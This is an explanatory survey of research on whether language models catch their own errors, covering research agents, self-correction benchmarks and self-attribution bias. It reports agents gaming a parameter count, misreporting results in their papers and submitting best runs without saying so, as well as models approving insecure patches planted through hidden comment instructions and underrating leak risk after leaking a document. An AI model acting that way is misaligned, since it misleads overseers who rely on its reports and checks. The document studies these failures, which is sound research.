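# Whether language models catch errors in their own experimental work

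## What does it take for a model to catch its own mistake?

A research agent is a language model that plans experiments, runs them with tools and reports the results over many steps. The language model itself, called the base model, only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output to the model, and keeps notes from one step to the next. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and picks its own next action within that stage, so a chatbot that a scientist prompts at every turn does not qualify.

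*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system that carries out a whole project, from a goal in plain text to a written report, with no human step in between. One agent picks an open problem and writes the program that will score solutions. Another agent tries to cheat that program. Further agents search for solutions, for up to about an hour each, and a last one writes the report. Three such runs cost between $7.59 and $9.97 each. Paying a person to check the work costs more than the run itself, so it matters a good deal whether the agents catch errors themselves.

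### From hypothesis to claim

In an invented example, an agent wants to know whether a small image classifier makes fewer mistakes if its training set also contains a mirrored copy of every picture. It writes a program that trains the classifier three times with the mirrored copies and three times without. It repeats the training because each run starts from random numbers, and a single run could do well by chance. A setting called the seed fixes those numbers. The program writes six error rates to a file: 8.1, 8.4 and 8.3 percent without mirroring, and 7.6, 8.0 and 7.5 percent with it. The agent averages each set and writes in its paper that mirroring lowers the error rate from 8.3 to 7.7 percent.

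An error can enter at any stage of an experiment. The plan may set up an unfair comparison. Adding mirrored copies doubles the number of training pictures, so if both classifiers go through their training sets the same number of times, the one with mirrored pictures gets twice as much training, and that alone might explain the gain. The code may also accidentally include test pictures in the training set, and then the classifier scores well on pictures it has already seen.

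Even when the agent's own code is right, the software it runs on may be faulty. *Ekka* (2026) presents a tool for diagnosing such faults and collects 17 real ones from two widely used programs for running language models. In one case, a small Llama model lost accuracy because the program loaded its weights without quantizing them (rounding them to coarser numbers), even though the chosen setting called for it.

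A model can also make a mistake when it reads off the result. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) examines language models that work out what a piece of code would return without running it. Sometimes a model followed every step correctly and then stated the wrong final answer.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined the next stage, the write-up, by comparing numbers in papers by research agents with the files those agents had left behind. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the files recorded that score for the baseline, the ordinary method the new one was supposed to beat. Another reported that a quantum circuit grew by a factor of 1.57, but the only matching entry in the files was a timing line showing that one step had taken 1.57 seconds. In the mirroring experiment, the equivalent mistake would be to report 7.5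 percent, the result of the best single run, as the average of three runs.

### Honest error, reward hacking and fabrication

That misprinted 7.5 could have had different causes. The agent may have copied the wrong line, which is an honest error. It may have trained the mirrored version twenty times and kept the lowest figure to improve its score. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score should measure. Or it may have made the number up without running the experiment, which is fabrication.

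Ganesan gives a clear example of reward hacking. A public contest asks for the smallest neural network that can add two ten-digit numbers, and the score counts the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Within two and a half minutes, an agent reported a network with a single parameter. It had rewritten four of the weights as constants in the program, which the score did not count; a strict count gave five. The agent fabricated nothing, and the network did add. The agents themselves listed the loophole under "review risk".

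Usage of the term varies. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reserves it for a paper that deceives its verifier into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result. Some of the study's collaborators thought that settling too early on a negative result was close to the same thing. This section uses the term more broadly, for any gain in score without the substance to justify it, because that sense also covers the parameter trick.

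A person who reads only the finished paper has little chance of telling these cases apart, because the printed sentence is the same in all of them. The trace, which is the full record of the agent's steps, commands, code and outputs, could distinguish them, but readers often never see it. Only 38 percent of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined release the traces or seeds needed to reproduce a run. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three agents across 13 fields of computer science and found fabricated results. It also named a reviewer that sees only the manuscript as a further reason to doubt how faithful such papers are.

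Even a search of the agent's files may not show whether a reported result is supported. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers by hand, of which 211 were claims about results. Of these, 53 lacked proper support. In 47 of the 53 cases, the value was somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. The other six values appeared nowhere in the available files, but the agent had not necessarily invented them. Some came from earlier literature, and others looked like calculations the agent had done while writing and never saved.

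The common picture of agents making up their data therefore fits this sample badly. But the 47 cases may not all be honest errors, because the files look the same whether an agent deliberately reported its best run as the average or copied the wrong line by mistake.

### Noticing, locating, repairing, reporting

When people say that a model "caught" a mistake, they may mean that it noticed, located, repaired or reported it. Suppose the classifier trained with mirrored pictures has an error rate of 0.9 percent, far below that of any other run. Noticing means that the model's output flags this figure as suspect, and implies nothing about an inner life. Locating means finding the line of code that made the mirrored copies before splitting off the test set, which put copies of test pictures into the training data. Repairing means splitting first and rerunning everything that depended on the bad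 split. Reporting means telling the reader about the problem, even when the earlier steps are incomplete and the cause of the suspect figure is still unknown.

Each of these can happen without the others. A model can suspect that a number is wrong but blame the wrong line of code. It can also remove a fault by luck, without finding it, when it rewrites the whole program. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an earlier study, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many near-identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The transcripts showed that the agents were aware of the practice, but their papers mentioned it only in passing or not at all. A test that measured only whether the agents could recognise the problem would have passed them, even though they failed to report it properly.

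Two of Ganesan's agents found that the checking program they had been given crashed because someone had left blanks in it. They worked around the fault and said so in their notes.

Researchers call part of this process self-correction, meaning that a model finds and repairs an error in its own earlier output. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of work up to May 2024, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide self-correction into an initial response, feedback on that response, and refinement based on the feedback. Noticing and locating an error both fall under feedback, and repairing it is refinement. The scheme doesn't include reporting the error, which is reasonable because most of the tasks in those studies involved answering questions, not writing papers.

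Whether a model catches its own mistake depends heavily on where the feedback comes from. In intrinsic self-correction, the model relies only on its own review of its work. External feedback is information that doesn't come from the model's judgement alone, such as a test result, a measurement or a correct answer. Kamoi and colleagues identified producing feedback, rather than acting on it, as the bottleneck, and models of that period struggled to correct their reasoning unaided. They also set aside, as unrealistic, experiments that gave the model the correct answer to check against. This objection applies even more strongly to research, because researchers don't run experiments whose results they already know.

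Harnesses often prompt agents to review their own work anyway. The instructions printed in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) tell the agent to name an alternative explanation for its result, and later to reread its report as a sceptical reviewer and name the weakest point in the argument. These checks are intrinsic unless the agent also goes back to the data.

### Crashes, failed tests and odd numbers

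How hard an error is to notice depends on the evidence it leaves. A crash is easy to notice because the program stops and prints an error message, which usually includes a line number that helps locate the mistake.

The next way a model can catch a mistake is through a failed test, where the output does not match what someone wrote down beforehand. A test catches only the errors its author thought to check for. One of Ganesan's unattended runs searched for a shorter sorting network, a fixed series of compare-and-swap steps that puts any 31 numbers in order. The record was 180 steps. An agent wrote the scoring program, which passed its trial on known cases and then rejected all 23 invalid solutions that an auditing agent gave it. But the score ran backwards, so a network of 179 steps would have ranked below one of 180 and never reached the final report. The checks covered whether the program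 accepted the right networks, but not whether it ranked them correctly. The error did no harm only because the search never found a network of 179 steps.

A silent error lets the program finish normally but yields a wrong result. The test pictures in the training set are an example. The program outputs only a number, and someone would have to know roughly what it should be to notice that it is odd. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that no general check exists for silent bugs because the correct output depends on the function, the data and the context, so each kind needs its own check. Several of the faults in *Ekka* were found because a second program running the same model gave different results, but a new experiment has no second program to compare with.

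Code that language models write is prone to the same problem. Morabito and Wu (2025), in *When the Code Autopilot Breaks*, had models build machine-learning software for small devices and found programs that compiled but failed later, often in ways that standard validation missed. Ganesan's evaluator for a chip design had a similar fault. It read the number of layout-rule violations from the wiring software's first pass instead of its last. Nothing about the number showed that it was wrong, and a person had to read the logs to find the fault.

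### Scoring a checker

Measuring how well a model notices mistakes requires a set of results already known to be right or wrong, and two numbers. The detection rate (also called recall or sensitivity) is the share of wrong results that the checker flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct results that it flags. Both are needed, because a checker can get a perfect detection rate by flagging everything or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing.

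Suppose an agent produces 100 results, 30 of them wrong. It then checks its work and flags 40 percent of the wrong results and 10 percent of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Right | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

Of the 81 results the agent accepts, 18 are wrong, or 22 percent. Before the check, 30 percent of results were wrong. The improvement is perhaps smaller than one would expect from "catches 40 percent of its errors."

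The difference between the two rates is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = detection rate − false alarm rate

In the example J is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A perfect checker has a J of 1. At zero the flags fall on right and wrong results alike. If the check flags 40 percent of the wrong results and also 40 percent of the right ones, the agent accepts 18 wrong and 42 right, and 18 out of 60 is 30 percent, just what it was at the start. The agent has thrown away 40 results and the rest are no more reliable than before. In general, with a share p of wrong results, detection rate d and false alarm rate f, the share of wrong results among those accepted is

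p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

and when d equals f, the factors cancel and only p remains.

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, hides this. A checker that approves all 100 results is right 70 times. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two automatic judges that looked for rule violations in 1,000 items, of which 83 were violations. The first judge found 76 percent of the violations and had a false alarm rate of 15 percent. The second found 57 percent and had a false alarm rate of 8 percent. The second judge has the higher accuracy, at 90 percent against 85, but the first has the higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49.

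Another advantage of J is that it does not depend on the proportion of wrong results in the test set. That proportion affects how likely a flag is to be correct. In the example, 12 of the 19 flags are correct. If only 5 percent of the results were wrong, about one in six flags from the same check, with the same J, would be correct.

J gives missed errors and false alarms the same weight, but in research a missed error can lead to a false published claim, while a false alarm leads to a rerun. A checker that flags 90 percent of wrong results and 60 percent of right ones also has a J of 0.3. Given 100 results, 30 of them wrong, it accepts 31, of which only 3 are wrong, and discards 42 right ones.

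## Can a model correct its own reasoning without outside help?

In 2023 several groups reported that a language model could improve an answer just by criticising it and trying again. In Self-Refine, a method by Madaan and colleagues, the model repeatedly gives feedback on its own answer and revises it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Self-Refine among the early methods in which one model supplies both the feedback and the revision. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, the model writes comments on one attempt and uses them in the next. Both groups reported higher scores. If such loops worked for reasoning in general, a research agent could check its own analysis without a test, a second program or a person.

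Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can recognise a wrong answer doesn't avoid it in the first place. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on benchmarks where earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. GSM8K has 1,319 school maths word problems, CommonSenseQA has 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and the 100 questions from HotpotQA require combining several facts. Each model answered, then reviewed and revised its answer up to twice. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full sets and the other models on samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA.

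### Why the early gains vanished

In Reflexion's test on HotpotQA, and in a similar method called RCI, a program compared the model's answer with the correct one after each attempt and stopped the loop if they matched. The model therefore could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without this stop signal. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

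| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, correct answer decides when to stop | Revised twice, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The stop signal could account for most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA, which offers five options per question. A program that crossed out each rejected option and guessed among the rest would, on average, find half of the answers GPT-3.5 had missed within two tries. This would raise the score from 75.8 to 87.9 percent, close to the 89.7 percent that GPT-3.5 reached by reviewing its work.

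The other two models also scored lower after reviewing their answers. Llama 2 fell from 62.0 to 36.5 percent on GSM8K. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5 to 90.0 percent, a difference of three questions out of 200 that may be due to chance. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review prompt, and none of them raised either model's score on GSM8K or CommonSenseQA.

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. It changed its answers far more often on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the wrong options usually sound relevant, so a request to look for problems can push the model towards one of them.

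Huang and colleagues also objected that the comparisons ignored how many calls each method makes to the model. Two rounds of review take five calls, which could instead be used for self-consistency, the obvious alternative, which asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer. They compared this kind of voting with multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7 percent of the time. With six answers each, debate reached 83.2 percent and voting 85.3 percent. With nine, debate reached 83.0 percent and voting 88.2 percent. Debate helped, but voting on the same number of answers helped more. The comparison was hardly needed for a model reviewing its own answers alone, since that had already done worse than a single answer.

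Self-Refine had a different flaw. One of its tasks was to write text containing a given set of words, and the feedback prompt described this task more fully than the first prompt did. The original paper reported that revision raised the score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and revision lowered that to 75.1. Kamoi and colleagues found that some of Self-Refine's first prompts contained worked examples with the wrong labels, while the revision prompts were correct.

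### Finding an error and fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models could find a mistake and whether they could repair it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, all written by PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model. For four kinds, people without special training marked the first wrong step in each solution and agreed almost perfectly. For the fifth, which is about closing brackets in the right order, a program did most of the marking.

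Five models then had to name the first wrong step, or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9 percent correct when it judged one step at a time. GPT-4-Turbo reached 48.3 percent, Gemini Pro 16.1 percent, and GPT-3.5 at most 15 percent. PaLM 2, the only one checking its own work, reached 24.7 percent. (*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) takes up the separate question of whether models have a "blind spot" for errors in their own text that they would find in someone else's.) More careful checking also had a drawback. When the models reasoned at length about every step, they more often found fault with solutions that had no errors. Tyen and colleagues suspect that each extra judgement is another chance for a false alarm.

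In the repair test, PaLM 2 was told where its first mistake was. It rewrote that step, making up to eight attempts to get a different one, and continued from there. In the control, it restarted from a random step.

| Puzzle | GPT-4 finds the mistake | PaLM 2 fixes wrong answers, told the location | Same, random location | PaLM 2 breaks right answers, told the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 44.3 | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
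| Tracking shuffled objects | 65.3 | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 67.7 | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 42.7 | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Closing brackets | 44.3 | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

Right answers appear in the last column because a solution can contain a wrong step and still end correctly. Knowing the error's location roughly doubled the repairs on most puzzles, so finding the error was a bottleneck. "Can correct" is still generous, because even with the location, PaLM 2 repaired fewer than half of its wrong answers on every puzzle. The location is also outside information that an agent at work doesn't have.

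Tyen and colleagues simulated checkers of varying quality and estimated that this kind of repair starts to help once the checker finds 60 to 70 percent of the mistakes. They trained a small model to find mistakes, and it beat PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles, but its best score was 37.7 percent.

### Fixed answers and broken ones

Revision can fix a wrong answer or break a right one, and the change in accuracy is the difference between the two:

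change = (share wrong × share of those fixed) − (share right × share of those broken)

Suppose a model gets 75 percent of its answers right, and revision fixes 20 percent of the wrong ones and breaks 10 percent of the right ones. Revision adds 0.25 × 0.20, or 5 percentage points, and removes 0.75 × 0.10, or 7.5 points. Accuracy falls by 2.5 points, although the model is twice as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to break a given right one.

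These two rates follow from the detection rate and the false alarm rate. If a question has one right answer and the model replaces every answer it flags, each false alarm breaks a right answer. To fix a wrong answer, the model has to flag it and then find the right one. The checker in the worked example flagged 40 percent of wrong results and 10 percent of right ones. If half of its replacements for wrong answers are correct, it fixes 20 percent of wrong answers and breaks 10 percent of right ones, as in the calculation above. A check that is good enough for throwing out doubtful results can therefore still make the results worse when the model uses it to rewrite them.

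Write r for the share of wrong answers fixed and b for the share of right answers broken. Revision then raises accuracy only if accuracy starts below

r / (r + b)

which is two thirds in the example. Repeated revision drifts towards the same value if the rates stay constant: 75 percent becomes 72.5, then 70.75, and eventually 66.7. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes a model of this kind by Liu and Meng, who treat each answer as moving back and forth between right and wrong.

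Strong models therefore have more right answers to break. Tyen and colleagues calculated the effect for the shuffled objects task, where PaLM 2 fixed 43.9 percent of wrong answers and broke 6.7 percent of right ones. At those rates, a model that began at 50 percent accuracy would rise to 68.6 percent, while one that began at 99 percent would fall to 92.8 percent. The size of that fall is uncertain because the 6.7 percent represents only three broken answers out of 45, but accuracy would clearly drop.

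In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. Revision corrected 122 of its 349 wrong answers (35 percent) but made 159 of its 2,921 right answers wrong (5.4 percent), so accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points.

The errors a strong model still makes may be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22 percent for a DeepSeek model, which more often set the problem up wrongly. GPT-3.5 corrected 68 percent of its errors over three rounds of self-correction, while the DeepSeek model corrected 20 percent in the first round and then stopped improving.

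### When checking is easier than producing

For each study in their survey, Kamoi and colleagues checked whether the model's first answer was the best it could give with the information available. By that standard, they found no reliable case up to May 2024 of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone.

They did find exceptions where an answer is much easier to check than to produce. If the task is to name politicians born in New York, a model can check its list one name at a time. If the task is to combine four given numbers to make 24, it can check an answer by doing the arithmetic. Self-correction also worked when a reliable outside source supplied the feedback, such as a search engine or a program that runs the code. A fair test would let the model use the search engine for its first answer too. Training models to self-correct worked as well, often with more than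 100,000 examples of feedback. Zhang notes that researchers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reconsider their answers.

How much easier checking is can be measured. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the gain from letting a model filter its own answers. In their main experiments the model writes 128 answers to each question and scores every one, and a program keeps those with high scores. The gap is then

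gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all answers

If the 100 results in the earlier worked example were all answers to one question, the gap would be 78 − 70, or 8 points. The gap is zero if the scores carry no information. The model doesn't rewrite anything, so the gap measures only the value of its judgement.

Song and colleagues tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models of up to 72 billion parameters, using versions that had not been trained to follow instructions. On trivia questions, having a model check its own answers improved accuracy by less than one point for every Qwen-2 model they tried. The largest answered 41 percent of the questions correctly, but checking added nothing because it required the same facts the model lacked when answering.

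Small sudoku puzzles should be the opposite case, because filling in the grid takes a search, while checking it takes one look at each row, column and box. The largest Qwen-2 model got 8.8 percent of its solutions right and had a gap of 17 points, so its accuracy almost tripled after filtering. But the gap was close to zero for the three smaller Qwen-2 models, which suggests that a model can fail to check a task even when checking is easy in principle. Song and colleagues suspect that these models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but few checked sudokus.

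Research contains both kinds of task. A model can find the misreported average in the mirroring experiment just by adding three numbers and dividing. But noticing that one classifier had twice as much training as the other requires the same understanding that would have prevented the unfair comparison.

A model can also learn from its own verdicts. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained Google's Gemma 3 models on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 31.0 to 44.8 percent when it judged the solutions itself, and to 53.3 percent when they were judged against the correct answers. The 12-billion-parameter model scored nearly the same either way, at 52.8 and 53.6 percent. The 1-billion-parameter model barely improved. These puzzles are a favourable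 case for self-correction because they have exact solutions, which a model can test against each speaker's statement.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The models that Huang, Tyen and Song tested date from 2023 and 2024. Newer results are more mixed.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 hard problems in 11 fields, from mathematics to law, and had another model grade the answers against a checklist of about ten items each. The models hardly improved when they had five turns to revise their answers without feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and ended at 31.3 percent, GPT-5 scored 29.1 percent, and DeepSeek-R1, which produces long reasoning before it answers, lost 0.1 points. When the models were told which items they had missed, most of the large ones passed 90 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4 percent.

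Tyen and colleagues saw the same gap between finding errors and fixing them. The guided scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because a list of missing points reveals part of the answer. Unaided results also vary by task. Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to competition mathematics problems but gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench.

Zhang's study covers 29 models with openly available weights. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the questions about passages, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and for 9 of 26 on questions about whether a correlation supports a causal claim. In a separate test with 11 models, Zhang varied the request to revise. When it encouraged switching more strongly, the models changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

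Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gain on GSM8K, from 17.4 to 43.0 percent. Its starting score is strangely low, given that GPT-3.5 scored 75.9 percent on the same test in 2023, so some of the gain may come from a poor first attempt, as it did in Self-Refine. Zhang could also recheck the full answer records for only two of the 82 combinations of model and test, so the counts are best treated as rough.

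Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that self-correction mostly improved results. They chose tasks where they expected a second look to help. In SAT problems, the model must set variables to true or false so that a long logical formula comes out true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after revision.

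| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
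| Gemini Pro (3 Pro Preview; 2.5 Pro on HLE) | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The SAT gains are large and look like real correction, because revision changed at most 2.1 percent of all answers from right to wrong. Within BBEH, the gains were also larger on tasks that two other language models had rated as easy to verify (correlation 0.65).

The HLE gains are less convincing. Claude Haiku 4.5 at first answered 11 percent of the questions correctly. Revision made most of those answers wrong (8.5 percent of all questions) and changed another 11 percent from wrong to right. That looks more like answering again from scratch than like correcting. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a vote among several answers, so Huang's objection about compute still applies to their results.

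The contrast between benchmarks is clearest in the study's strongest models. On SAT, Gemini 3 Pro Preview corrected all its errors and kept all its right answers. On HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6 percent of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3 percent from right to wrong.

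## Does a model judge its own work more leniently than someone else's?

In almost all of these experiments, the model reviewed its own answers. When it missed an error, it may have lacked the knowledge to see it, or it may have been able to see the same error in anyone's work except its own. These two causes call for different remedies in a research agent. An agent that lacks the knowledge needs outside help, but if it only misses errors in its own work, it might be enough for the harness to present its code as someone else's. Researchers try to separate the two causes by giving a model the same work twice, once as its own and once as another author's.

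### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui plants the same wrong answer either in the user's message, after the question, or in the model's own turn, which the model then continues. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the planted answer is 3. The model corrected the 3 to 2 when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own turn, the model stopped there without correcting it.

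The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning error, and 448 solutions with errors that other language models had really made. Tsui counts how often the model still reaches the right answer and calculates

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7 percent of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7 percent when it was in its own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 42.7/99.7, or 57 percent. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning was 64.5 percent. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it doesn't show how good a model is overall. A model that recovers from 90 percent of the errors in a user's message and 45 percent in its own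 turn has the same 50 percent blind spot as a model that recovers from 10 percent and 5 percent.

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error cut the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 11.7 to 86.8 percent, so the model could evidently solve the problems and needed only a prompt to recheck its work. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used to train chat models, which are mostly polished answers. In the common collections, the median example contains no word such as "wait" or "however". When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. Models trained for long reasoning, whose training includes many such corrections, had little or no blind spot.

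Nobody asks the model to check for errors in either condition, though. The model is expected to reply to a user's message, but it can end its own turn once that turn contains an answer. Part of the blind spot may therefore reflect whether the model keeps writing, which "Wait" forces it to do.

The results were very different for errors that the models had made themselves. Tsui took wrong answers from three small models, of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them, depending on the model and the test, so they had the knowledge to catch at least those. They missed the rest even when the errors were presented as someone else's, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to catch them. Tsui therefore warns against reading 64.5 percent as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves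 in actual use.

### Rating a patch in the same conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models directly for a verdict. They tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main coding test, a model wrote a patch (a change to existing code) for a problem from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. A patch works if it passes the tests that come with the problem. The researchers chose problems that an older Llama model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common.

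The model then rated how correct the patch was, on a scale up to 10. In the same-turn condition, it wrote the patch and the rating in one response. In the previous-turn condition, the patch appeared in the model's earlier turn and the user asked for a rating. For the baseline, the user supplied the patch in a new conversation without naming an author. A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates the same work more favourably when the conversation presents that work as its own.

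To measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones, the researchers used the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off, so the AUROC doesn't depend on choosing one, as J does. It also has a simpler meaning. Take one working and one failing patch at random:

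AUROC = P(working patch has the higher rating) + ½ P(the ratings are equal)

Ratings that carry no information give 0.5, and ratings that always put the working patch first give 1.

The AUROC was 0.99 in the fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. Ignoring ties, the ratings put 1, 8 and 11 out of every 100 pairs in the wrong order, respectively. These figures come from one rater and are not an average over the ten models. The rater is Claude Sonnet 4 according to the paper's text, but GPT-5 according to a figure caption.

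The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. A failing patch that goes from 3 to 6, for example, overtakes a working patch with a 5. Equal leniency toward every patch, such as adding two points to each rating, would have left the order and therefore the AUROC unchanged.

The bias also affected decisions about safety. Khullar and colleagues hid instructions to write something insecure in code comments, and kept the cases where the model followed them. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 after it had sent the document. Swings toward a higher risk rating were five to ten times less common.

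Simply telling the model who wrote the patch did not have this effect. In fresh conversations about insecure patches, the researchers said that the model had written the patch, said that another model had, or did not name an author. A model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other across these three conditions. This may not hold for every task. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models scored selections that they or other models had made, and the labels "self" and "other" shifted the scores.

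### Why fixed examples overrate a self-checker

Khullar and colleagues call an evaluation on-policy if the model judges output it has just generated, and off-policy if it judges fixed examples from another model or a person. Developers often test checkers off-policy because they can collect patches once, run the tests on them once, and reuse them for every new model.

The bias mostly disappeared when the researchers placed another model's patches in the rater's own turn. The AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and the previous-turn format, as high as in a fresh conversation. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that asking the agent to rate its own work at the end of the session does not make its ratings less accurate.

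The developer would also choose the wrong cut-off. Suppose 95 of 100 failing patches in the fixed set get a rating below 5, and 20 of those 95 get a 3 or a 4. The developer sets the harness to reject everything below 5 and expects a detection rate of 95 percent. If the agent gives its own failing patches two extra points, those 20 get a 5 or a 6 and pass, and the detection rate is 75 percent.

Results were mixed in the off-policy tests, where models rated work they had not generated. Presenting an essay as the rater's own made only three of the ten models more lenient on average, and Gemma 3 became much harsher. But in 200 computer-use scenarios, some models did underrate the risk of actions they had not generated. All these tests were short. Khullar and colleagues did not study agents that had worked on an experiment for hours, which would have a far longer conversation history.

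### Judging code in a fresh conversation

Older research on whether models favour their own work compared different texts. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models judge summaries of articles and found that models prefer their own, a tendency known as self-preference. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries, self-preference rose in line with that ability. The researchers took this as early evidence that models favour their own texts because they recognise them.

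A model may prefer its own work because the work is better, not because the model is biased. To separate the two, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own response with a "gold" judgement, a proxy for the response's actual quality, and counts only the difference as self-preference. For code, tests can provide the gold judgement.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgments of code with test results. Eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions written by the same models or by human programmers. The paper measured each judge's leniency towards each author as the share of functions the judge accepted minus the share that passed the tests. GPT-4-turbo's leniency was 0.41 for its own Java functions and between 0.19 and 0.35 for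 those of the other models. The difference was statistically significant but negligible in size, and no other model favoured its own code.

All eight judges appeared to underrate human code. This is partly because the researchers kept only human functions that passed the tests, so every wrong verdict on them counted as underrating. But that selection can't explain the whole effect, because GPT-4-turbo accepted only 53 percent of the human Java functions, compared with 72 percent of all working Java functions. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model.

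GPT-4-turbo's larger problem was that it judged code badly regardless of who wrote it. It accepted half of the failing Java functions and rejected 28 percent of the working ones. Its J was 0.22 on Java and 0.11 on Python.

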